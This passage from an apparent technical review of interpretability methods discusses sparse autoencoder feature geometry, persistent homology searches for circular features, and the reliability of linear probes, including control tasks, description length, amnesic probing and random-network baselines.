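Most of these controls would take little compute. Fay and colleagues needed about 37 seconds of GPU time for each barcode of 4,096 activations, whereas computing the variance of the same cloud takes a fraction of a second. Adding an untrained network requires only another pass over the same inputs.

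## Feature directions as points

Each point in a cloud of feature directions is a column of an SAE's dictionary, so a feature that activates on every tenth word counts as much as one that activates once in a million words. In a cloud of activations, by contrast, common kinds of input supply many points. The feature directions also depend on training choices such as the size of the SAE's dictionary, the strength of the sparsity penalty and the random seed that sets the starting weights.

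SAE training usually keeps every dictionary vector at length one, so two features are near each other only if their directions are similar. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine similarity between −0.03 and 0.03, which puts them 1.39 to 1.44 apart. If most features are unrelated, most points in the cloud are therefore nearly equidistant, with some groups much closer together.

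A feature can also be a point in a different space, which has one coordinate for each input. Each coordinate is how strongly the feature activates on that input. Two features are close if they activate on the same inputs. *Learning Coherent Representations* (Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues, 2026) compares this cloud of features with the cloud of inputs and notes that the two usually have very different shapes.

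They prove that the shapes match under a condition they call coherence. Each feature must activate on a tight group of inputs, and each input must activate a tight group of features. Every input must also lie close to the average of the inputs on which some feature activates, and every feature must lie close to the average of the features that some input activates. If these hold with tolerance ε, and the averaging doesn't stretch distances, loops appear and vanish in the two clouds at scales that differ by at most √ε. Day features that each activate on one short stretch of a ring could meet the condition. But an ordinary SAE isn't guaranteed to meet it, because a sparsity penalty limits how many inputs a feature activates on without requiring those inputs to be close together.

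### Maps of feature neighbourhoods

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer and used UMAP to show which features lie near one another. The dictionary had more than 4,000 features for the layer's 512 neurons, according to Anthropic's short summary of the work.

A map like this is convenient for browsing thousands of features. It is weaker evidence about how the features are arranged, because Bergam and colleagues found UMAP very unstable in tests on nearly equidistant points. UMAP also links every point to its nearest neighbours, so a feature gets neighbours on the map even if all the others are almost perpendicular to it. Listing the cosine similarities beside the map would reveal these cases.

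Mapper graphs of features have a similar weakness. In one graph of SAE features from GPT-2 small, the first of three linked groups activated on phrases such as "attributed to", the second on words such as "connect" and "belong", and the third on phrases such as "in conjunction with". Readers can find a plausible pattern in many sequences of three word lists, so the apparent progression from abstract relationships to more explicit ones may be a coincidence. Graphs of shuffled or simulated features would show how often such patterns arise by chance.

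### The search for features that can't be split

Engels and colleagues clustered the dictionary vectors in the original space, without a map. They were looking for features that need more than one dimension, and their definition excludes any feature that is reducible. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude may be independent parts, for example, and dog breeds would be parts that are never active together if each breed has its own direction.

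Real data rarely meet either condition exactly, so the team measured how close each candidate comes. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations:

S = min I(a; b)

It is 0 if some rotation makes the parts independent, as is always possible for a Gaussian cloud. The mixture index is the largest share of the points f that fits inside a thin band around a line:

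M = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

where the maximum is over directions v and offsets c, and ε is 0.1. Two features that are active equally often but never together score at least 0.5, because one of them is zero for half of the points. A uniform ring scores about 0.22. Seven tight clusters spaced evenly around the ring score 2/7 ≈ 0.29, because a line can pass through two of them. A good candidate therefore has a high S and a low M, but these scores barely distinguish a continuous ring from seven separate groups.

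To score each GPT-2 cluster, the team rebuilt activations using only the features in that cluster, and left out any activation on which none of those features was active. They computed both indices in the planes of principal components 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5, then averaged the results across the four planes.

| | GPT-2 small | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 7 | 8 |
| Features | about 25,000 | 65,536 |
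| Clustering method | spectral clustering | links to the 2 nearest features, kept if the cosine is at least 0.5 |
| Clusters | 1,000 | about 2,700 |
| Clusters inspected by eye | about 500 | about 2,000 |
| Circles found | days, months, years of the 20th century | days, months |

In Mistral, words for the weekend lay between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" lay between December and January. These extra points match the calendar, which makes the order more convincing.

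When the team ranked the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by S × (1 − M), the days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. They had already found these circles by eye, so the ranks show that the scores can pick out known examples. The ranks also depend on how the two scores are combined. Under another ranking, the months fell to 105th, while the days and years stayed near the top.

The scores are less reliable as a guide to unknown features. Several clusters that ranked above the days had no obvious meaning, and Engels and colleagues say it is unclear why they didn't find more interpretable examples. One possible problem is the estimate of mutual information, which sorts the points into a grid of 1,600 cells. If a cluster is rarely active, its few points can make independent coordinates look related by chance, which raises S.

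### Persistent homology in place of inspection

Looking at thousands of plots is slow, and a plot of two components can miss a shape that needs more than two. Setlur's *Finding Multidimensional Feature Manifolds Using Persistent Homology* tries to automate this step. The method clusters the features in the same way, rebuilds activations from each cluster, keeps the first 20 principal components and computes the loops. It then gives each cluster two "ring scores", meant to be high when one loop dominates. One score uses each loop's persistence, scaled by the size of the cloud, and the other uses the ratio of each loop's death to its birth.

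Setlur calls the results underwhelming. One cluster with p-values below 0.05 on both scores had three longer bars rather than a single dominant one. Many of the cluster's top-activating tokens were a capital E at the start of a text. He searched the top tokens for names of days and months but never found the weekday cluster, so he could not test whether persistent homology would detect its ring.

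The p-values are also easy to misread because they compare each cluster's score with those of other clusters. About 5% of clusters will therefore have p-values below 0.05, whatever the data contain.

Setlur suggests that he may have sampled too little text (a million tokens), or that the problem was using a public SAE when Engels and colleagues trained their own. The second explanation is less convincing, because they trained SAEs only for Mistral 7B and used public ones for GPT-2.

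Even if it had been given the right cluster, the method might have missed the circle. Engels and colleagues describe their rebuilt clouds as cones, because the first component measures how strongly the features are active, and the circle widens as that component increases. Weak activations lie near the tip. A complete cone has no loop, since any circle around it can slide down to the tip and shrink to a point. If the sample includes enough weak activations, the loop's bar will be short. Rescaling every rebuilt activation to length one would turn the cone back into a ring.

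### One ring, many dictionaries

Engels and colleagues trained small SAEs on points spread evenly around a circle. An SAE with two features used both on every input and used its constant offset to position the circle. An SAE with ten features spread them around the circle, with no natural choice of directions, and used only some of them on each input. The same data thus produced a dictionary of two points in one case and a ring of ten points in the other.

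The table shows what the methods in this report would find if an SAE covered a circle with evenly spaced directions of length one.

| Directions | Cosine between neighbours | Linked at a threshold of 0.5 | Loop is born | Loop dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.50 | No | no loop | no loop |
| 5 | 0.31 | No | 1.18 | 1.90 |
| 7 | 0.62 | Yes | 0.87 | 1.95 |
| 10 | 0.81 | Yes | 0.62 | 1.90 |
| 20 | 0.95 | Yes | 0.31 | 1.78 |

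With the threshold used for Mistral, the cluster search would find this circle only if the dictionary had at least six directions for it. Fewer might be enough for real day features, which probably share a common component that raises their cosine similarities. But the number of directions depends on the dictionary's size and the sparsity penalty, so the network may have a circle even if the search finds no cluster.

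Engels and colleagues also tested their search on two circles in perpendicular planes, and it recovered both almost exactly. This test was easy because each point lay on only one circle, whereas a real activation combines many concepts at once.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied the harder case of concepts that form a curve or surface. If the curve or surface lies in a k-dimensional subspace, they say an SAE captures it when one fixed group of at most k features can reconstruct every point on it. Otherwise the SAE may tile it, with different features covering different regions. They call this shattering if the features hardly overlap, and dilution if many redundant features cover each region.

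They prove that capture is possible if the right k features exist, the SAE reconstructs the activations well, and the absolute cosine between any two features in the dictionary is below 1/(2k − 1). For a circle, k is 2 and the limit is 1/3. The theorem therefore does not apply to a dictionary that contains the clusters Engels and colleagues look for, whose neighbouring features have cosines of at least 0.5. It also assumes an idealised encoder rather than a trained one.

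To test the theory, Bhalla and colleagues built a dataset from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, tori and helices, each placed at random in 128 dimensions. Every data point was the sum of points from four of the shapes. They trained SAEs with 512 features on this data and varied only the number of features that could be active at once, from 3 to 25.

With few active features, the SAE used the same features for unrelated shapes. With an intermediate number, a compact group of features covered each shape. With a large number, redundant features covered every region. Changing this one training setting reorganised the dictionary while the data stayed the same. This is the clearest evidence that we can't infer how a network's concepts are arranged directly from the arrangement of a dictionary's features.

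The exact best setting is harder to interpret. Capture peaked near four active features, but four randomly chosen shapes span about ten dimensions on average, so four features can't rebuild all of them. The features grouped most cleanly when 8 to 16 were active, which better matches the number of dimensions.

### Dilution in Llama-3.1-8B

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 features. For each of several concepts, such as days, years, colours and temperature, they added features one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. Accuracy kept rising until the number of features was well above the number of dimensions the concept occupied, then levelled off. They conclude that the SAEs were in the dilution regime.

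The standard for capture is slightly too strict for a ring, because it allows only two features. SAE coefficients can't be negative, so two features reach only the wedge of the plane between them. In the toy SAE with two features, the offset made up for this. But in a real dictionary the same offset applies to every input, so a ring centred on zero needs at least three features. One extra feature can't explain a plateau well past the expected number, so the conclusion still seems right.

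Individual features covered parts of each concept. Different features covered different days, for example. Among the features for calendar years, some activated on years ending in a particular digit, and others carried information about the decade. A point cloud of such features would not form a simple line from early years to late ones, although the activations themselves follow a smooth curve.

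Bhalla and colleagues took three features each for colours, days and temperature, and tested whether five measures of similarity could recover the three groups. Cosine similarity between dictionary vectors didn't recover them, and neither did the correlation between activation strengths. Two measures based on which features are active together did much better.

One of these was the probability that one feature is active given that another is. The other came from an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. If s_i is +1 when feature i is active and −1 when it isn't, the model fits

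p(s) ∝ exp( Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i )

where the first sum is over pairs of features. The term h_i accounts for how often feature i is active overall. J_ij is positive if two features tend to be active together after allowing for all the others, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Features that jointly span a shape should have positive couplings, while features that each cover a separate part should have negative ones, so strong couplings of either sign can reveal a group.

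This result shows that cosine similarity can miss a group, but not that it generally does. The cluster search found the days in two models using cosine similarity. This comparison involved only nine features, and the way they were chosen may have worked against cosine similarity. If the team used the same step-by-step selection as before, each new feature had to explain what the previous ones left over, which favours features that point in different directions. Three features chosen to span a ring can have low or negative cosines even if a larger set would form a connected chain.

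When applied to a whole dictionary, the Ising method recovered groups of features for temperature, colours and political bias, as well as an unexpected group for measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts. Bhalla and colleagues still describe this kind of analysis as a workaround, because features that respond to several things at once make the groups less distinct.

### Agreement between dictionaries

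Two SAEs trained with different seeds may learn different directions for the same ring. If each covers the ring with five evenly spaced features, and one set is rotated by 36 degrees relative to the other, each feature's best match in the other set has a cosine similarity of only 0.81, even though both sets span the same plane. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why SAE features are known to vary across runs. They cite "Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" (Paulo and Belrose, 2025).

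In their own experiments, they compared SAEs of different types rather than different seeds. They matched features across SAEs using optimal transport, which pairs up two sets of points with the least total mismatch. The dictionary vectors agreed only weakly, activations on random text agreed slightly better, and activations on inputs from a single concept, such as days, agreed strongly. They conclude that the SAEs share the geometry of a concept but not the individual features.

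Some of that agreement is expected, because the SAEs all reconstruct the same activations fairly well and so must preserve most of the differences between days. The result is good evidence that SAEs retain the geometry, but not that a researcher needs an SAE to find it. We also can't tell from it how much two otherwise identical runs would differ.

### Separating the network from the dictionary

The most direct check is to look for the structure in activations that the SAE hasn't reconstructed. Engels and colleagues did this for Mistral 7B by projecting ordinary layer-8 activations from weekday arithmetic prompts onto the plane their search had found for days, and they again saw a circle. The plane came from the SAE, which had no day labels, and the points came straight from the network. A plane fitted to the days in these prompts would have been weaker evidence, because in thousands of dimensions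 it is easy to find a plane that puts seven clusters in a chosen order.

A second check is to repeat the search with several seeds, dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties, changing one at a time. The comparison should use the subspace that each group of features spans, since groups from two dictionaries can span the same plane without sharing any direction. A ring that appears in the same plane in most of these dictionaries is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

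Repeated runs can still share a bias because they all minimise a similar loss. To measure this bias, researchers could train the same kind of SAE on Gaussian data with the same covariance as the real activations, then repeat the whole search. The results would provide a null distribution for Setlur's ring scores, showing how often clusters score highly when the data contain no rings. To test whether the structure comes from the network's training, researchers would also need to train an SAE on the activations of an untrained network.

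## Linear probes: what can be decoded

A researcher using a linear probe starts by choosing a property and labelling each input with its value. With maps, barcodes and dictionary searches, the researcher finds a structure first and then has to work out what it means.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained linear probes on the layers of several image networks. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error on validation images fell at almost every step, from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. Hewitt and Liang note in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) that two groups working on language independently introduced the same idea in 2016.

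### Training a probe

For an activation h and K classes, a probe computes

p(y | h) = softmax(Wh + b)

where W has one row of weights per class, b has one offset per class, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Training changes only W and b. A probe for the seven days on activations of 4,096 numbers has 28,679 trainable numbers.

Training minimises the cross-entropy on n labelled activations, usually with a penalty on the size of the weights:

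L = −(1/n) Σ log p(y_i | h_i) + λ‖W‖²

The cross-entropy is convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. But if some W and b separate the classes perfectly, doubling them lowers the loss further, so without the penalty the weights would grow forever.

For a numerical property, least squares replaces the cross-entropy. If the rows of A are activations and the rows of Y are the values to predict, the solution is

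W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) used linear probes to decode spatial relations from sentences such as "The cup is above the table". In Llama 3.2 3B, the probes were almost perfect and did as well as nonlinear ones.

A sound protocol needs a training set to fit W and b, a validation set to choose λ and the layer, and a test set to measure accuracy. Choosing the best of 32 layers by test accuracy would bias the reported accuracy upwards.

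### Separability in thousands of dimensions

Accuracy on the training set means very little. A two-class probe on 4,096 numbers has 4,096 weights and one offset. To fit labels of +1 and −1 to 4,097 points, it has to solve 4,097 equations of the form

w · h_i + b = y_i

in 4,097 unknowns. If the points are in general position, meaning that they avoid coincidences such as three on a line or four on a plane, the equations have a solution for every possible labelling. The probe then gets 100% even if a coin toss decided each label. Cover proved in 1965 how fast this ability fades as points are added. With 8,194 points in 4,096 dimensions, exactly half of all labellings are still separable.

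The weekday cloud has only 140 points, so a probe could fit any labels to it. A weight penalty discourages such fits, because they often need large weights, but it doesn't make the training accuracy informative. Accuracy on new sentences is informative because it would be about 50% if the labels were assigned by coin toss.

### Held-out accuracy and shared confounds

If a probe beats chance on held-out inputs, the activations contain something that predicts the label. It may not be the property the researcher meant to test, because training and test sets often share confounds.

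Suppose we label each of the 140 weekday sentences by whether it describes a pleasant event. All seven versions of "On Monday, she missed her train" get the same label. A random split puts some in the training set and others in the test set, so the probe can succeed by recognising the sentence template. Keeping all seven versions of each template in the same set prevents this, but there are still only 20 independent examples, one per template.

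Sometimes splitting the data can't remove a confound. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. As a control, the study trains new probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, which preserves only the labels' relationship to position.

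All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance. Differences this large make it unlikely that position alone explains the result, though some other difference between states at the same position could still be responsible.

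### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang asked whether a probe reads a linguistic property from the activations or learns to work it out itself. They trained probes to tag parts of speech on about 40,000 sentences, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. Their control task assigns each distinct word a random tag that stays the same in every sentence, so "train" might be tagged as an adverb wherever it appears. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag.

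Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weights limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The hidden layer of 1,000 units adds 0.1 points on the real tags and more than 20 on the random ones. Even the linear probe memorises a good deal. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, didn't reliably make the nonlinear ones more selective, but shrinking the hidden layer did.

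The nonlinear probe also often mistagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, an error the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the nonlinear probe detected separate cues for plurals and proper nouns and combined them. If so, its output reflects a combination that ELMo may never have computed.

Selectivity can also change how we compare layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Word identity is probably easier to decode from the first layer, and many words almost always have the same part of speech. The probe's higher accuracy on the first layer is therefore weak evidence that this layer represents parts of speech better.

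However, control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) extracts tags by prompting the model. This method reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although the study's other tests had suggested the opposite. The study therefore questions the assumption that random labels isolate the probe's own contribution. I think this doubt is justified, because a method can memorise a word's tag only if the activations identify the word.

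### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how much effort a probe needs to become accurate. In its setup, Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe shared by Alice and Bob gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits.

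In the online version, Alice sends the first t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, use them to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(block i + 1)

where p_i is the probe trained on the first i blocks.

Suppose there are 1,000 labels with two equally likely values. If a probe needs only ten examples to give the right label a probability of 0.99, the total is about 24 bits: 10 for the first ten labels and about 14 for the other 990. A probe that guesses until it has seen 500 examples, and then gives the right label the same probability, needs about 507 bits, even though both probes have the same final accuracy.

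The variational version charges for the probe's weights directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E Σ log₂ p_θ(y_i | h_i)

Here α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, β is the trained distribution, and the expectation is over weights θ drawn from β. Weights that don't have to be precise take few bits to send.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment using a probe with two hidden layers. Each cell shows the result for real tags, followed by the result for random tags.

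| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Online code (kbits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before any context) | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

Sending the tags without a probe would take about 5,100 kbits. At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, because the random tags depend only on the word, but the code for them is much longer. Of ten probe designs tested at this layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave a shorter code for the real tags.

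The variational version prunes unneeded units during training, so researchers don't have to search for a suitable probe size by hand the way Hewitt and Liang did. At layer 1, it reduced the two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

Description length separates trained from random weights more clearly than accuracy does. In one comparison, the code was 192 kbits for trained weights and 294 kbits for random ones, while the accuracies were 97.8% and 95.7%. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses the measure. But code length depends on the number of examples and the family of probes, so it can only be compared between clouds that went through the same procedure.

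### How powerful a probe should be

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes. They define the goal as estimating mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the activation R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

A probe's expected cross-entropy is never below H(T | R), so subtracting that cross-entropy from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information the activations R contain about T. If T is the day of the week and all seven days are equally common, H(T) is log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits. A linear probe with a cross-entropy of 0.51 bits then gives a lower bound of 2.3 bits, and a nonlinear probe with a cross-entropy of 0.21 bits gives a tighter bound of 2.6 bits. On this view, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and the activations encoding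 the answer, so researchers should always use the best probe they can train.

The same reasoning casts doubt on probing itself. A layer is a function of the input, so by the data-processing inequality it cannot contain more information about the label than the input does. Pimentel and colleagues add that different sentences almost never give identical embeddings in BERT, another early language model, so its embeddings also lose no information. A perfect probe would therefore find the same amount of information about the label in the raw text as in the embeddings.

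Alain and Bengio discussed the data processing inequality in 2016, because their probes improved with depth even though information about the input cannot increase from layer to layer. They compared a picture of a lion with a printout of an image file's bytes. The printout contains more information, but a person could recognise the lion quickly only from the picture. Similarly, a network turns its input into a form that later computation can use easily, and a linear probe measures progress towards one such form.

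Pimentel and colleagues accept that the field needs a formal definition of ease of extraction. Description length is one candidate. They also propose comparing the embeddings with a control function c(R), for example one that replaces a word's contextual embedding with a fixed vector for that word. The gain is

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

BERT's estimated gain in information over the control was positive for parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical dependencies, it was positive in every language analysed, but BERT had at most 12% more information than the control. Most of what a part-of-speech probe finds is therefore available from the word without its context. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that this method and Hewitt and Liang's are equivalent if the control is random.

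The dispute over how powerful a probe should be seems to me largely about purpose. A researcher who wants to find out whether a layer has discarded some information needs the strongest probe available, because a weak probe's failure proves little. Showing that the activations are arranged so that the information is easy to decode requires a simple probe, since a powerful one would also succeed with many other arrangements.

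In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) use a probe with no trained weights. To detect references to France, they take the activation for the word "France", subtract the average activation over all the country names, and use the result as the probe's direction. In 91.5% of attention heads in Llama 3 8B, country names were on average more similar to indirect descriptions of their own country ("the country of the Eiffel Tower") than to those of other countries. Memorising labels can't explain this result, because the probe isn't trained, but an average similarity doesn't establish how accurate the probe is as a classifier.

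### What a probe's weights represent

It is tempting to treat a probe's weight vector as the direction in which the network represents a property. Tehenan and colleagues describe it as roughly the difference between class averages. This is right if the activations within each class scatter equally in all directions. For two classes that have the same covariance matrix Σ and averages μ₀ and μ₁, the best weights for normally distributed activations are

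w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Suppose two coordinates each have a standard deviation of 1 within a class, and a correlation of 0.9. The class averages differ by 1 in the first coordinate and not at all in the second. The formula gives w ∝ (1, −0.9). The second coordinate contains no information about the class by itself, but subtracting it cancels most of the noise in the first.

| Direction | Accuracy | Accuracy on new data with no correlation |
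|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages, (1, 0) | 69% | 69% |
| Trained probe, (1, −0.9) | 87% | 65% |
| What remains after removing the probe's direction | 60% | 63% |

The trained probe classifies the original data much better, but its weights point 42 degrees away from the difference between the classes. The cosine similarity between two probes' weights can therefore depend on how the noise is distributed as well as on how the network arranges the concepts.

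### Decodable information and amnesic probing

A layer may still contain information that no later step uses. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026), the model Ministral 3 8B evaluated nested true-or-false expressions by writing out one step at a time. Linear probes could recover the result of a step with over 90% accuracy while the model was working on the next two steps.

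Chun and colleagues also measured manifold capacity. For two classes it is 2/N*, where N* is the number of dimensions a random projection must keep for the classes to stay linearly separable. Capacity for a step's result peaked just before the model wrote that result, fell to near its random baseline, and rose again when a later step needed it. They conclude that probes detect whether the model has retained a result, while capacity detects whether the result is ready to be used.

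The timing fits this account, and the second rise persisted when the model was told to mask the earlier results in its working. But the evidence is correlational. Even when capacity is low, a later layer could read a result that is separable along only one direction, if the layer's weights are already aligned with that direction.

Amnesic probing tests use more directly by removing the information and measuring how behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced it in *Amnesic Probing* (2021). The removal has three steps:

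1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove the component of every activation along the probe's weights: h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w.
3. Train a new probe on the results, and repeat until no linear probe beats chance.

The network then computes its output from the altered activations. In BERT, removing part-of-speech information badly damaged predictions of missing words. Removing information about where phrases begin and end made almost no difference, although ordinary probes could decode it well. Across the properties tested, probe accuracy did not reliably predict how much removing a property would hurt BERT's predictions.

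The main objection is that the removal also damages other information. In the two-coordinate example, a new probe still gets 60% after one round, so the procedure runs again and deletes the rest of the plane, including the second coordinate, which never differed between the classes. In BERT, removing a property with many classes can delete hundreds of the 768 dimensions.

Elazar and colleagues compared each removal with the removal of equally many random directions. This controls for how much information is lost, but not for what that information is. Kumar, Tan and Sharma argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) that a probe relies on whatever correlates with its label, so its directions are likely to contain features related to the property. Removing those directions can therefore destroy features the network needs for other reasons.

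A gentler edit projects out only the difference between the class averages, (1, 0). This leaves the second coordinate, which has the same distribution in both classes, so one round is enough. Belrose and colleagues generalised this in 2023 by proving that linear predictors can't improve on a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same average activation, and they derived the smallest edit that makes the averages equal. Even this edit removes whatever else varied along the same direction, and a nonlinear predictor may still recover the property. A drop in performance after the edit therefore only suggests that the network uses the property, and the network may use it even if performance doesn't drop.

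### What linear probes miss

A failed linear probe is weak evidence that the information is absent. If one class forms a ring and the other forms a larger ring around it, no straight line separates them, but distance from the centre does. Lee and colleagues list a similar case in which a recurrent network encodes a token's position in concentric layers.

In language, the usual example is syntax. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words with a single weight matrix, reached 89.0% accuracy, and a probe with two hidden layers reached 93.9%. They conclude that a bilinear function can't extract some of the information about syntactic trees. The evidence is less clear than the gap suggests, because the two-layer probe also scored higher on the control task, with 92.0% against the bilinear probe's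 82.4%. When they tuned both probes for selectivity, the bilinear probe reached 91.0% and the two-layer probe 92.8%, so much of the original difference may have come from memorisation and poor regularisation.

Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, with a nonlinear output layer instead of a linear one. The model got about 95% of validation problems right, but a linear probe on the same hidden states got only about 20%. In some runs the model arranged the numbers in circles anyway, and in those runs the linear probe worked.

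They also prove that any feature read through a linear interface must occupy the same subspace in every context. This is close to true by definition, since the theorem covers only features that a linear function can decode, so the experiment is more informative. The layers of an ordinary transformer also contain nonlinear steps, and a linear probe may not be able to decode features that only those steps read.

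Superposition is another possible cause of failure. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) explains the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. For example, five features in a plane could have directions of length one spaced 72 degrees apart, numbered in order around the circle, with feature 1 pointing to the right. An activation is the sum of the active features' directions.

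If only one feature is active at a time, a linear probe can detect feature 1 perfectly. Its horizontal coordinate is 1, and no other feature's exceeds 0.31. The trouble starts when two features can be active together:

| Active features | Position | Is feature 1 active? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.00, 0) | Yes |
| 1 and 3 | (0.19, 0.59) | Yes |
| 1 and 4 | (0.19, −0.59) | Yes |
| 2 and 5 | (0.62, 0) | No |

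The point for features 2 and 5 lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, so no line can separate it from them. With at most two features active, there are 16 possible combinations, and the best linear probe gets two of them wrong. A nonlinear classifier could identify all 16 because each lands on a different point.

A linear probe can therefore still work when feature directions overlap, as long as few features are active at once. The overlaps can also be much smaller in thousands of dimensions than in a plane, which may be why linear probes so often work on language models.

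### SAE features as classifiers, and new kinds of input

An evaluation by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), cited by Saurez and colleagues, found that SAE features don't consistently outperform simple linear baselines on probing tasks. SAEs are meant to undo superposition, so their features might be expected to make better classifiers than probes trained on raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for an advantage where one seemed most likely: with few labelled examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test inputs from a different distribution.

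The result is less surprising given that each feature of an SAE with a ReLU encoder is itself a linear classifier, active when a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates exceeds a threshold. In the five-feature example, no single SAE feature of this kind could detect feature 1 without error either. With enough labels, a probe trained for the property should match or beat any single SAE feature. A classifier that combines several SAE features can draw nonlinear boundaries, but only ones built from features in the dictionary. SAEs can still be useful for finding concepts that nobody has labelled, which probes can't do.

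Distribution shift is a problem for both. In the two-coordinate example, the trained probe relied on a correlation in its training data. When that correlation disappeared, the probe's accuracy fell from 87% to 65%, below the 69% of the simple difference between averages. The network and the meaning of the label had not changed. Ordinary held-out accuracy would not have revealed this weakness, because the test set would have had the same correlation.

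Scattered evidence from real models supports the same conclusion. Bartoszcze and colleagues report that probes can identify directions for "truth" in language models without labels, but that problems with generalisation persist. Word analogies are an older example that also depends on linear directions, though it doesn't involve probes. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe word vectors solved 75% of analogies on one test but fewer than 30% on a larger one.

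A researcher can check for the problem by holding out whole sources of text, not just individual sentences. For the days of the week, that could mean training the probe on the twenty templates and testing it on web text. The researcher can also compare the trained probe with the difference between class averages, which takes almost no computation. If this simpler direction does better on the new text, the trained weights were probably fitted to something specific to the templates.

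## Tests with known factors: how much of the representation a probe finds

A researcher who probes a network's activations on web text has labels for one property, but no list of everything else that differs between the sentences. Images drawn by a program come with such a list, because a few randomly chosen factors, such as the position and colour of each object, determine every pixel. The researcher can then predict the activations from the factors to measure how much of the point cloud's variation the factors explain.

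In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) use known factors to test linear probes on image models. They argue that an accurate probe is weak evidence of how a network organises its inputs, because a probe can also be accurate on a wide network with random weights.

### Why a probe can read random features

Forward R² measures a probe's success as the share of a factor's variance that the probe's predictions explain. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the factor's average.

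Suppose a network's features are random waves, cos(w·z + b), where z holds the factors and w and b are random. No single wave is proportional to a factor. But a weighted sum of enough waves can approximate almost any smooth function over the range of the data, including the factor itself. For k factors and d random features, the best linear readout has an expected squared error of at most

kK²B² / d

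where K limits the size of each feature and B measures how large the readout's weights need to be. Doubling the number of features halves this limit, although the features have learned nothing.

The limit applies to the best possible readout, which a probe trained on few labels may not find. It also doesn't show whether the few hundred or few thousand numbers in a real activation are enough, so researchers have to test untrained networks directly.

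### Untrained networks as a baseline

For language, the results depend heavily on the task. *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (2023) describes a 2017 experiment in which linear probes on recurrent networks with random weights reached up to 80.7% accuracy on SST-2, a test of classifying sentiment as positive or negative. In the 2023 paper's own tests on another dataset, the best random network reached 76%, but the average was 57.8%, so the best of many random networks is a misleadingly strong baseline.

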